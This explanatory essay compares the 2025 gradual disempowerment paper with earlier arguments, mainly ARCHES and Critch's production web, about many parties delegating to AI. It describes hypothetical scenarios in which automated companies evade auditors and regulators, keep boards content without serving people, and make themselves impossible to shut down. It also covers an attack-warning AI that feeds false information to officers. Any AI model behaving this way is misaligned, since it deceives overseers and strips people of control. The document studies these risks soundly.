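# Gradual disempowerment compared with earlier arguments about multi-party delegation to AI

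## What does it mean to delegate to AI, and why count the parties?

Gradual disempowerment is the gradual loss of human influence over society's main systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that this loss could become permanent even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. For about five years before that, other writers on AI risk had discussed a related concern, that the greatest danger lies in many people and organisations delegating tasks to many AI systems at once. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary for that discussion.

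Krueger also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The shared author makes some similarity likely, but does little to settle whether that paper repeats the earlier argument in new words or describes a danger that the earlier writers had missed. Krueger's five co-authors did not work on ARCHES, and the 2025 paper gives ARCHES one sentence in its survey of related work. A fair comparison has to start with a few terms, because the two texts sometimes use the same word in different senses.

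### Delegation and its principals

To delegate to AI is to hand a task or decision to one or more AI systems that act on someone's behalf. A person delegates when she lets a program answer her email, and a bank delegates when it leaves loan decisions to software. Critch and Krueger favor this term partly because it avoids the dispute over whether machines have goals or a point of view. Their account focuses on the actions of people, who hand over responsibility for a task and remain accountable for the systems they hand it to. An "AI system" can then be any collection of automated decision-making units, from a simple tool to what they call a society of machines.

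A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from principal-agent theory, a family of economic models in which one party acts for another, as a builder does for a homeowner. The homeowner cannot tell beforehand whether the builder is any good, which economists call adverse selection, and cannot watch afterwards how carefully he works, which they call moral hazard. Inspections and guarantees reduce the resulting loss but do not eliminate it, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this point to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the term to a supervising AI that assigns subtasks to other AIs. In the debate about multi-party delegation, however, the principals are people and human institutions.

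### Four cases

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by whether it involves one or several human principals and one or several AI systems, always listing the humans first. Home heating can illustrate all four combinations.

Suppose Ana lives alone and lets an AI system run the heating in her flat. This is single/single delegation, because there is one principal and one system. Critch and Krueger think successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Ana must be able to understand to some degree how the system works and what it will do (comprehension), tell it what she wants (instruction), and override it when understanding and instruction break down (control). If she asks for the lowest possible bill and wakes up in a flat at nine degrees, her instruction has failed, because she also wanted to be warm. Single/single alignment means succeeding in making one AI system do what its one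 principal wants.

Ana then buys two more systems, one to charge her car and one to heat her water, and her case becomes single/multi delegation. All three wait for the cheap electricity at two in the morning, and together they blow the fuse. No interests conflict, because the systems serve only Ana. Each works well on its own, but the household doesn't. Turning systems off raises the same difficulty. Critch and Krueger compare it to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day, but not all of them at once.

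Now suppose Ana's building replaces its separate heaters with one boiler, and a single AI system runs it for all twelve households. This is multi/single delegation. The machinery is simple again, but the residents want different things. A couple on the ground floor want 23 degrees, a student on the top floor wants a low bill, and no setting will satisfy them both. The residents have to decide whose instructions count and who may shut the system down. Critch and Krueger suggest that shutting down some shared systems should perhaps require everyone's agreement, while for others it may make sense to let any one party order a shutdown.

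In multi/multi delegation there are many principals and many systems. Two hundred households on Ana's street each have a heating system, and all the systems buy power in the same market. Each picks the cheapest hour. So many pick the same hour that the price rises, and on the coldest night of the year their combined demand burns out the local transformer. Every household made a reasonable request and every system carried it out, but together they caused a blackout. Critch and Krueger attribute a similar event in financial markets, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to trading algorithms that competing parties were running at the same time.

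The electricity company could largely solve the street's problem by offering different households different cheap hours. Critch and Krueger acknowledge grounds for this kind of optimism. In 1987, states signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists had discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger contrast this with the First World War, in which armies fought with machine guns and mustard gas but used tactics that lagged behind both. They do not predict which pattern AI will follow, but make the value judgement that it is wise to think through the problems of multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society urgently needs the answers.

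### What counts as one party

On Critch and Krueger's definition, a whole institution can count as a single principal if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to treat it as one human. Ana's building would qualify if the residents voted on a temperature and one caretaker entered it, but its twelve households would be twelve principals again if they began sending the boiler contradictory instructions. Exactly when an institution should count as one principal is an open research question, according to Critch and Krueger. The question matters a good deal for firms and governments, which often present a single position in public while disagreeing in private.

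Counting AI systems is similarly difficult. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as several when they run on separate computing units, physical or virtual, with dense communication within each unit and little between them. By that test, Ana's heater, car charger and water heater are three systems if each makes its own decisions, and one system if a single program in the manufacturer's data centre controls them all. In some situations both descriptions are useful. Critch and Krueger warn, though, against calling a fleet of machines one big agent, because that hides how hard it is to divide tasks among the units and to balance each unit's freedom against the performance of the whole.

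By Critch and Krueger's account, much of the technical research on catastrophic risk from AI up to 2020 began with one person delegating to one machine, which is much easier to study, and left the other cases for later. They object that the simple case does not last. Outsiders will want a share in the control of any system powerful enough to affect them. Its creators, who worked as one team while success was uncertain, may disagree over what to do with it once it works. They also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have strong reasons to build an equivalent. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will increase the number of principals, systems or both.

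This claim is about incentives, and it does not cover how bad a world with many users and machines would be. But if it holds, a method that works only for one user and one machine will soon be used in conditions its designers did not study.

### People outside the count

Even a perfect count of principals leaves out people who delegated nothing but are still affected. When the transformer on Ana's street burns out, the lights also go off for a neighbour who heats with wood and owns no AI system. One principal with one system can also affect outsiders, for example if Ana's heating runs a noisy pump all night above somebody else's bedroom.

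Economists call such a side effect an externality, meaning a harm to people who had no part in the choice. Critch's example, described in the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, is air pollution. People drive to work because the trip is worth it to them, but the exhaust spreads to everybody, and the harm eventually exceeds the drivers' benefit. In a 2020 podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Critch named externalities that arise among many competing AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk, by which Critch means the risk of human extinction.

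Critch and Krueger's preferred word, "stakeholder", slightly blurs the distinction between people who delegate to an AI system and people who are only affected by it, because in ordinary English a stakeholder is anyone with something at stake. They define their four cases by counting only those who delegate, but their discussion of self-driving cars starts with two cars and two passengers and ends by observing that each car implicitly serves many people and institutions. "Principal" is a safer term for someone whose instructions an AI system is meant to carry out. The distinction matters a great deal when a company replaces its staff with software. The company is the principal, and the software may serve it flawlessly, but the people who used to do the work are not principals.

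### Why "delegation" rather than "alignment"

Critch and Krueger built ARCHES around delegation, although most researchers who worry about AI going wrong speak of alignment. They define AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well according to the values of another entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. They still consider single/single alignment the first and simplest requirement for bringing highly intelligent systems into society safely, and they think more complicated arrangements are very unlikely to turn out well without it.

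Their reason is that the meaning of "aligned" becomes less clear as the number of parties grows. It is fairly clear what it means for Ana's heating to be aligned with Ana, but much less clear what it would mean for the shared boiler to be aligned with twelve households that disagree. Adding systems makes the word ambiguous in another way. Two hundred heating systems might be "aligned" because each serves its own household, or because together they produce a result the street can live with, and on the night of the blackout only the first is true. "Delegation" stays clear, because two hundred households can delegate to two hundred systems whether or not the outcome is good.

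In the podcast, Critch made the same point using money, describing many people and many AI systems in constant interaction, with some of the people rapidly getting rich and others rapidly getting poor. Critch said of the technology, "It's aligned for some of them," and expected a long and important debate about the rest. Critch and Krueger draw their line at survival because one can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling that debate. Nearly everyone agrees that an Earth on which humans cannot live would be a bad outcome, even if they agree on little else.

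Kulveit and colleagues instead broaden "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they apply it to economies and states as well as AI systems. In this sense, an economy can be misaligned even if every AI system in it follows its instructions exactly. A reader familiar with ARCHES, where alignment is mainly a relation between a machine and its user, could see this as a contradiction.

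### Leverage

People can have a say as principals or through leverage, the influence they have because others need something from them, such as their work, taxes, purchases, consent or military service. When a city's bus drivers strike, the buses stop and the city has to negotiate. The drivers do not run the city, but they have influence because it needs them and cannot quickly replace them. If the buses drove themselves, the drivers could still strike, but the city would not have to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues mention that unions' leverage shrinks in this way once AI offers employers an alternative.

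Leverage can also shift from one party to another. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income from the proceeds. A state funded by its citizens' taxes depends on their work and cooperation. Once the citizens live on the state's payments, the state has economic leverage over them.

The idea predates the 2025 paper. In 2020, Critch and Krueger used the phrase "trade leverage" in a scenario where automated corporations become able to sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. People would then have nothing to offer that the corporations needed, and so no way to influence what the corporations did.

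## How did earlier writers say delegation by many parties could end in catastrophe?

ARCHES begins with technology so powerful that people can no longer stop it. It later gives the number of parties as a reason to think such technology could appear without anyone having chosen it.

### Technology that people cannot stop

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if people could not stop or reverse the change. They consider a change unstoppable only if it would continue even if every living person agreed to end it. Steering it into another form does not count as ending it.

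An AI system could be prepotent without being cleverer than people. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system responds, and Critch and Krueger think AI systems that multiplied and used up resources too quickly for governments to intervene would be prepotent in the same way. They also think it might be enough for an AI system to do science and engineering better than the world's best human experts combined, or to be so persuasive that nations gave up control of their resources, perhaps gradually.

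Critch and Krueger's ARCHES starts from prepotence rather than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect far superior to the best human minds in nearly every field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2020), a research group at Berkeley, described prepotence in its announcement of ARCHES as a weaker property that is likely to come first. Critch and Krueger also wanted to avoid relying on a machine that behaves more or less like one rational agent, which Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume. On their definition, a network of companies and programs with no common plan can be prepotent. So can a technology that has already been in use for years, which means that something unstoppable could arise without anyone deciding to release it.

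Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent technology would probably make the Earth unsurvivable for humans if its makers took no trouble to prevent this. They call their reasoning the human fragility argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Any one way of making the Earth uninhabitable may be unlikely, but there are many, and an unstoppable change that goes on long enough could bring one about. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be unfit for humans.

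The argument depends mostly on the comparison with an arbitrary planet, which is open to question. Firms do not pick technologies at random. They start from a planet where people live and at first sell to those people. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the risk depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they decline to estimate it. They cite Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. They also ask why anyone should build prepotent AI at all when useful AI that people can still stop would be much safer.

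### From one party to many

The argument so far does not depend on how many people or machines take part. The multiplicity thesis connects it to delegation by many parties, since it implies that disputes over control, sales and imitation will soon turn one principal and one system into many.

Whether that situation is dangerous depends on how well people coordinate. ARCHES describes an optimistic view in which governments and companies can manage powerful AI by ordinary means, such as treaties and shared standards, and technical research on many-party delegation can wait. The Montreal Protocol supports this view, as does the history of the internet's basic protocols, which engineers agreed on through a body with no formal hierarchy.

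The pessimistic view rests largely on the flash crash of 2010. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper that classifies large-scale AI risks, reports that the crash wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The main difference from the other precedent, the damage to the ozone layer, is that traders had minutes to respond while governments had years. The crash is good evidence that programs that are each reasonable on their own can together cause something none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence of lasting catastrophe, because people stepped in and reversed the damage.

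To show why speed matters, Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from now half of all people could think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but polluting industries might also grow faster than anyone could regulate them, and people might try to seize power while the existing order was unstable. Critch and Krueger suspect that giving everyone a powerful and obedient AI system could destabilize society in a similar way.

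More operations also mean more chances for a catastrophic failure. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) imagined an AI operation that takes place a million times, where a single failure would be catastrophic. If each operation is safe with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them are safe is p to the power of one million. For that probability to reach even 55 percent, p has to be about 99.99994 percent. If each operation is 99.99 percent safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is practically zero.

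The calculation shows why "nearly safe" can be a misleading description of a widely used system. But it applies only where one failure is enough to cause disaster, and many AI failures are small enough for people to notice and correct. In the same post, Critch called progress on aligning one system with one user "inadequate" for preventing extinction-scale catastrophes. Critch also warned that fleets of machines that learned to cooperate might leave humans "gradually disenfranchised", because the machines would cooperate better and faster than people.

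### Three routes to disaster

Critch and Krueger distinguish the events that would put unsurvivable technology into use from the social conditions that would make such events more likely. One of the events is uncoordinated development (type 1a), in which no single team is mainly responsible for the dangerous technology.

Critch and Krueger give an example involving two groups. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks one important ability it would need to be prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the prepotent system, so neither tested whether people could survive it. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger and kept working because their own group's incentives favored it. Critch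 and Krueger compare this with countries that keep emitting carbon, and they call the build-up of combinable parts "AI pollution". To prevent it, someone would have to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do together, which is much harder than testing one product.

Economic displacement, which Critch and Krueger label type 2b, is a social condition that starts with the familiar replacement of workers by machines. They regard an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming as a bleak prospect for many people, but not yet as a threat to human survival. The threat comes if the process goes further. Idealists might set up corporations that run themselves, hoping to make finance or supply chains more efficient and open. Other such corporations might take up mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell the raw materials. If some group of these corporations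 could keep an economy growing by themselves, people would have lost their leverage in trade.

At that point the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent, even if no company in it was. By the fragility argument, its waste and resource use would then endanger people by default. Critch and Krueger allow that the leading corporations might prevent this by coordinating to give people, or at least permit them, the equivalent of welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. They doubt this would happen by itself, because nobody would be responsible for the economy as a whole. Displacement would thus lead to a case of uncoordinated development, with an entire economy in place of Group A's system.

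They consider only influence through trade in this passage. People also influence companies by owning them, taxing them, suing them and, if necessary, using the police. A complete argument has to explain why all of these would fail too, which Critch tried to do in 2021.

Human enfeeblement, type 2c, involves less conflict. If machines do most of the work, people may become weaker in body and mind. Critch and Krueger worry mainly about what weakened people would do with the dangerous technologies they inherited, including those unrelated to AI. They propose regularly measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills to catch any decline. They concede that most research on how the internet and other media affect health is observational, so it offers little guidance for policy. Enfeeblement also depends less on the number of parties than the other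 two dangers, since a single loyal assistant could weaken its one user.

ARCHES counts all three routes as catastrophes only if they end in human extinction, so futures in which people survive in a permanently diminished state don't qualify.

### The production web

The idea of an economy that runs without people is older than ARCHES. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described "ascended corporations", which are robot companies with robot workers and robot owners. His example starts with an ordinary battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its employees with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each replacement makes sense as a way to increase profits, but it also removes people whose other aims had tied the company to human life.

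Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another early account of gradual loss of control in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano expected machine learning to be better at reaching easily measured goals than at serving what people care about, so society would slowly lose its ability to steer. The essay also described a more sudden ending, in which influence-seeking AI systems take over.

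*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) turned the economic idea into a detailed story called the production web. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several powerful actors instead of one. In the story, researchers publish a new method for combining language skills with planning. Competing software firms use it to sell "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

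Automated companies also close deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. One of the companies writes a program that does software engineering and can improve the management assistant. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with very generous retirement packages.

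Critch then explains, in effect, why the other forms of influence fail. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their payments. Lawyers cannot show harm, because antitrust law mainly protects consumer welfare and the companies sell good products very cheaply. Board members keep their seats but can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have any reason to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low, and humanity dies out.

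Critch tells the story in two other slow versions, changing who does what.

| | Management first | Engineering first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that software takes first | Managers, sometimes chief executives | Engineers, sometimes chief technology officers | Managers, sometimes chief executives |
| What happens to banking | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers |
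| What governments do | They lose track of the companies | They lose track of the companies | They demand detailed reports, then relax the rules to attract business |
| How it ends | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The version in which banks adapt is the most informative of the three because regulators act in it. They require companies and banks to report what they spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then attract the automated companies with looser rules and prosper, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

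### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome stays much the same whoever performs the individual steps. Critch gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may take the lead, which makes it agent-agnostic. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

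In the production web, the process is competition to produce more and faster. Critch explains its stability with a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a given course, as a thermostat does when a room cools down. When a company departs from this course by keeping its human managers, it negotiates more slowly and charges more, so it loses its customers and its share of production to a faster rival. The same loop explains why the fate of the banks makes so little difference, since machines end up handling the money whether the banks automate or lose their customers to automated alternatives.

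If this is right, one can predict the general direction of events without knowing the details. One explanation of the final disaster would be that many agents each played a part and none was chiefly to blame. Another would be that competitive pressure created processes that gradually shut people out. Critch considers these explanations compatible, just as biology and chemistry both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The remedy based on agents would be to try to give every AI system a strong preference against marginalising people. The remedy based on processes would be to try to reduce competitive pressure and design more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch wants both. On this view, correcting or closing down one system at a time will not be enough.

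Critch found the same pattern outside the economy. Suppose two hostile countries build AI systems to detect attacks, each threatens total retaliation, and one country's system malfunctions. The system might launch the missiles itself, or it might give false information to the officers on duty, who then launch them as ordered. Putting humans in the loop changes who launches the missiles but doesn't remove the threat. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already used the term "structural risk" for dangers that come from the situation in which people act rather than from an accident or a bad actor. Critch added an emphasis on the control loops that keep such situations going. These loops can also be benign, and Critch endorsed a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for companies to compete at supplying good regulation.

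Three stories by one author with the same ending can illustrate that an outcome is robust, but they cannot test whether it is. A test would look for plausible versions in which something slows the process down. There are real precedents, such as when states that competed in trade still agreed to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The production web could happen only if that kind of agreement failed every time, in every major country, for as long as the automated companies kept growing. Critch suggests that such agreements might fail because any country that defects gets richer, but he does not estimate how strong that incentive is. Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection, that companies whose software really served their owners would not behave like this.

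### Who would be accountable?

Critch and Russell retold the production web in 2023 as part of a classification of AI risks by accountability. They sort risks into six types by asking whether a unified group created the harmful technology and, if so, whether it expected a large impact, expected harm or intended harm. The production web and the flash crash both fall under "diffusion of responsibility", the type for cases in which no group is mainly accountable.

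Before describing a catastrophe, Critch and Russell tell a smaller story about a program that uses public data to predict whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants and police use it to choose suspects. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some steal to get by, and their arrests confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell observe that part of humanity in this story has become disempowered, economically and legally, and claim that all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered". They used this wording a year and a half before the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

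In the 2021 version, the automated companies aimed, loosely speaking, to maximise production. In the 2023 retelling, they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human executives. The early benefits are also larger, with better living standards in almost every country. The world then changes so gradually that people cannot organise against the companies until the change is irreversible. By then, shutting the companies down would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine, even if it went well. If it went badly, people would go to war with the automated companies, or humanity would die before it had organised a defence.

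Critch and Russell describe a sequence of events leading to catastrophe. AI spreads while it is helping its users. Competition then pushes institutions to hand control to AI, because automation makes them faster and fast companies prefer to deal with each other. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the companies form a closed loop of production and consumption, and their trade gives them no reason to protect people.

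Earlier writers offer some comparisons for readers who doubt that an industry could escape the control of the people who built it. Colonies have depended on a home country and later rebelled against it. Governments have found the oil and tobacco industries very hard to regulate. Some species of ants feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees to survive. The oil and tobacco companies are the closest parallel, but people own them and work in them, and the companies exert political influence through other people. They show that an industry can resist control for decades, but not whether one could do so with no humans on its side.

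Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They want at least one institution to monitor the world's algorithms as a whole, including whether humanity could still shut them down, because auditing each company separately would miss a danger that arises between companies. They also call for a new technical discipline to analyse such systems.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, later added politics to the story. In their scenario, robots gain legal rights and AI systems run for office, so people become a minority of voters as well as of consumers. Machines turn farmland over to solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman wrote this after Kulveit and colleagues had published their paper, which they list among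 related work, so the political part can't show that the earlier argument already covered the state. In the 2021 and 2023 versions, governments appeared mainly as regulators that failed to keep up.

### How much of the risk?

Around the time of the 2021 post, Critch wrote in an online discussion that "the plurality" (the largest share, possibly less than half) of the probability they gave to existential failure came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. In a reply to Kosoy, Critch attributed the majority of the probability of extinction from advanced AI to unsafe agent-agnostic processes. The two remarks are not fully consistent, since the narrower category received the larger share, and they are best read as rough indications of emphasis.

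In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent. Critch attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), with 28 of those points falling before 2030. The other 50 points came from a slower process in which people cede control of the Earth after AGI exists, mostly by automating industries that can together sustain an economy without humans. Critch placed 40 of these 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

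The two figures do not overlap. Critch told a commenter that the 35 percent included any extinction that began with a loss of control, even if automated industry did the killing. The slower process therefore accounts for about 59 percent of the total risk. The figures also imply a 77 percent chance that humanity would die out later if it survived the arrival of AGI. These are one person's judgements and are not based on a published model.

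The 2024 post also changed the explanation. In the production web, competition drives people out although hardly anybody wants that. Critch now expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to knowingly tolerate the process and gain power from it until they too died. Critch called their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. Some successionists would be selfish or short-sighted, while others would welcome the change. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would obey successionists too. The evidence for this explanation is thin. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch judged that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, were comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

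As a remedy, Critch wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming and education, so that companies with money at stake would lobby for human survival. Critch favored health care and ran a health-care start-up. A commenter asked how people could keep such influence over regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they could not, and that they would have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. Patients, Critch added, still had some power as the final customers of medicine. Another commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, opponents of the process would have plenty of support but would struggle to agree that extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it.

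## What does the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper argue?

Critch's production web starts with companies and ends with human extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states currently serve people as well as they do. In January 2025 they argued that this is because these systems have so far needed people in order to function. If AI removes that need, they see little reason to expect the good treatment to continue. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter version, published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

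### The six claims

The argument has six steps, which Kulveit and colleagues set out in this order:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are roughly aligned with people. On the whole they produce what people want.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. As the systems rely less on people and more on AI, both of these will weaken, and the systems will serve people less well.
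4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events. The loss could be permanent and could end in extinction.

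Claims 1 and 2, about how societal systems work today, are premises. Claim 3, the prediction that these systems will serve people less well, is an intermediate conclusion. It follows if people's labour and choices are what keep the systems serving them. Claims 4 and 5, about bad rewards and influence between systems, are further premises that explain why the damage might grow and spread. Claim 6, the loss of human influence, is the final conclusion.

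The list leaves out one premise that the conclusion needs, that AI will replace people on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues defend this premise separately for the economy, culture and the state by describing the pressures that would lead people to adopt AI in each.

Wars and polluted rivers may cast doubt on the opening premise, but the argument requires only that people have something to lose. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, acknowledges in its summary of the argument that societal systems often produce results that are plainly bad for many people. It answers that humanity has still multiplied, grown richer and come to live longer.

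The premise about bad rewards is easier to see in a single company. Suppose a betting firm earns most of its profit from a few customers who can't stop. Its human staff already have a reason to pursue those customers, but some feel uneasy, some leave, and occasionally one talks to a journalist. An AI system told to raise revenue would find the same customers sooner and contact each of them at the hour when they are most likely to bet. The firm's incentive would be the same as before, but it would no longer have employees who were reluctant to act on it.

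### Explicit and implicit alignment

A societal system's alignment is explicit when people steer the system on purpose, for example by voting, suing or choosing one shop over another. It is implicit when the system serves people because it cannot run without them.

A mining town can have both explicit and implicit alignment. If residents elect a mayor who promises a clinic, and the mayor builds it, they have steered the town explicitly. If the mining company pays for the clinic because sick miners cannot dig, the alignment is implicit, and it works even if nobody on the company's board cares about miners. If machines take over the digging, the company loses its reason to pay for the clinic, even though the laws and the managers' attitudes haven't changed.

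The residents can still vote for a clinic, but explicit and implicit alignment depend on each other. People steer an economy explicitly when they buy things, and most people buy things with money they earned by working. The residents' vote also counts for more when the company needs their goodwill. Replacing the miners therefore removes the implicit reason to look after them and weakens their explicit means of insisting on it.

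Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. That is plausible, but the lack of such a society also makes the premise hard to test. In the lay summary of *Position*, they even write that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". The argument doesn't require a claim that strong. If laws, habits and moral convictions account for a third of the alignment, losing the rest would still matter, though it would be harder to call the result a catastrophe. How much of the alignment depends on human participation is probably the most important factual question in the dispute.

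### The economy

People influence the economy as buyers and as workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put consumption in the United States at about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and labour's share at about 60 percent. These can total more than 100 percent because consumption is a share of all spending and labour's share is a share of all income, which are two ways of counting the same GDP. Companies depend mostly on selling what households want, and households can pay largely because companies need their work.

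Earlier machines took over tasks in one trade at a time, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new jobs appear. A clerk displaced by AI may find that AI can already do the next job too.

Wages need not fall steadily as automation advances. Kulveit and colleagues draw on an economic model in which wages first rise and then collapse. In an invented furniture workshop, for example, making a chair takes ten tasks of one hour each, and a chair sells for $200 more than its materials cost, so a carpenter who does everything can earn up to $20 an hour. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at $1 each. Chairs become plentiful and the margin falls to $100, but each chair now needs only one hour of the carpenter's time, and that hour is worth up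 to $91 after the machines are paid for. Once a machine can do the tenth task for $1, nobody has a reason to pay the carpenter more than that.

Under this model, good wages during the early years of automation are not reassuring, because we would expect them whether human work will always be needed or will soon stop being needed. But the collapse depends on machines taking over the tenth task. If they never learn it, or if buyers insist that a person do it, wages can stay high indefinitely.

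Several pressures push companies towards that last task. One is the competition that drives Critch's production web, where firms run by people lose customers to faster rivals. Another is that raising and educating one more engineer takes more than twenty years, while copying a program that does engineering takes almost no time. Lawmakers move more slowly than both the competition and the copying. Finally, expectations can be self-fulfilling. Once students and employers believe that AI will soon do a job, they stop paying to train people for it, and human workers fall further behind.

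80,000 Hours describes how this might feel to those involved. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its competitors, who then adopt them too. Nobody feels a loss of power at this stage. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. The board still has its legal authority, but using it hurts the company each time, so the board will probably use it less.

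Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people remain well off but lose their share of influence. The economy might grow very quickly and households might live better than ever, while most investment goes into power plants and data centres that AI systems build for their own industry. Prosperity would make the change hard to notice. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. It could begin with ordinary competition for land. If a farmer can pay $500 a year for a hectare and a data centre operator can pay $5,000, the landowner has a good reason to evict the farmer. If this happens often enough, food becomes expensive for people who no longer earn wages.

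### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolving system in which ideas, customs and stories vary, spread and die out. Until now they have spread through people. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear, much as a virus can die out if it kills its hosts too quickly. Cultures have therefore had to be at least tolerable for the people who carry them.

This is a weak safeguard, since foot binding crippled women in China for centuries without dying out. The safeguard is still an implicit form of alignment because it works without anyone planning it, and it depends entirely on people being the carriers of culture.

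Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become a competitive alternative to people in both artistic creation and companionship, so it could compose a song and also recommend it as a friend would. One AI system might write an article, a second summarise it and a third decide who sees it. Ideas could then spread and change among machines, and it would matter much less whether they were good for anyone.

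The pressure to adopt AI is weaker in culture than in business, since people don't go bankrupt for preferring human novelists. But AI can write a story to one reader's exact taste at almost no cost, and an artificial companion is patient at any hour. People choose these things because they like them, and publishers and broadcasters follow their customers. 80,000 Hours adds that media companies might use AI to make their content more addictive for profit, and that the same techniques could later be used to persuade voters.

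Gradual disempowerment may not require AI to replace people completely. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in these teams let the assistant shape the result, their work may express values that people working alone would not have chosen. If the teams are also faster or better, their work will win anyway. On this account, values could start to drift long before any machine can do a whole job, while a person's name is still on every product. The study presents this as a possibility and does not measure how far such teams' output has drifted in practice.

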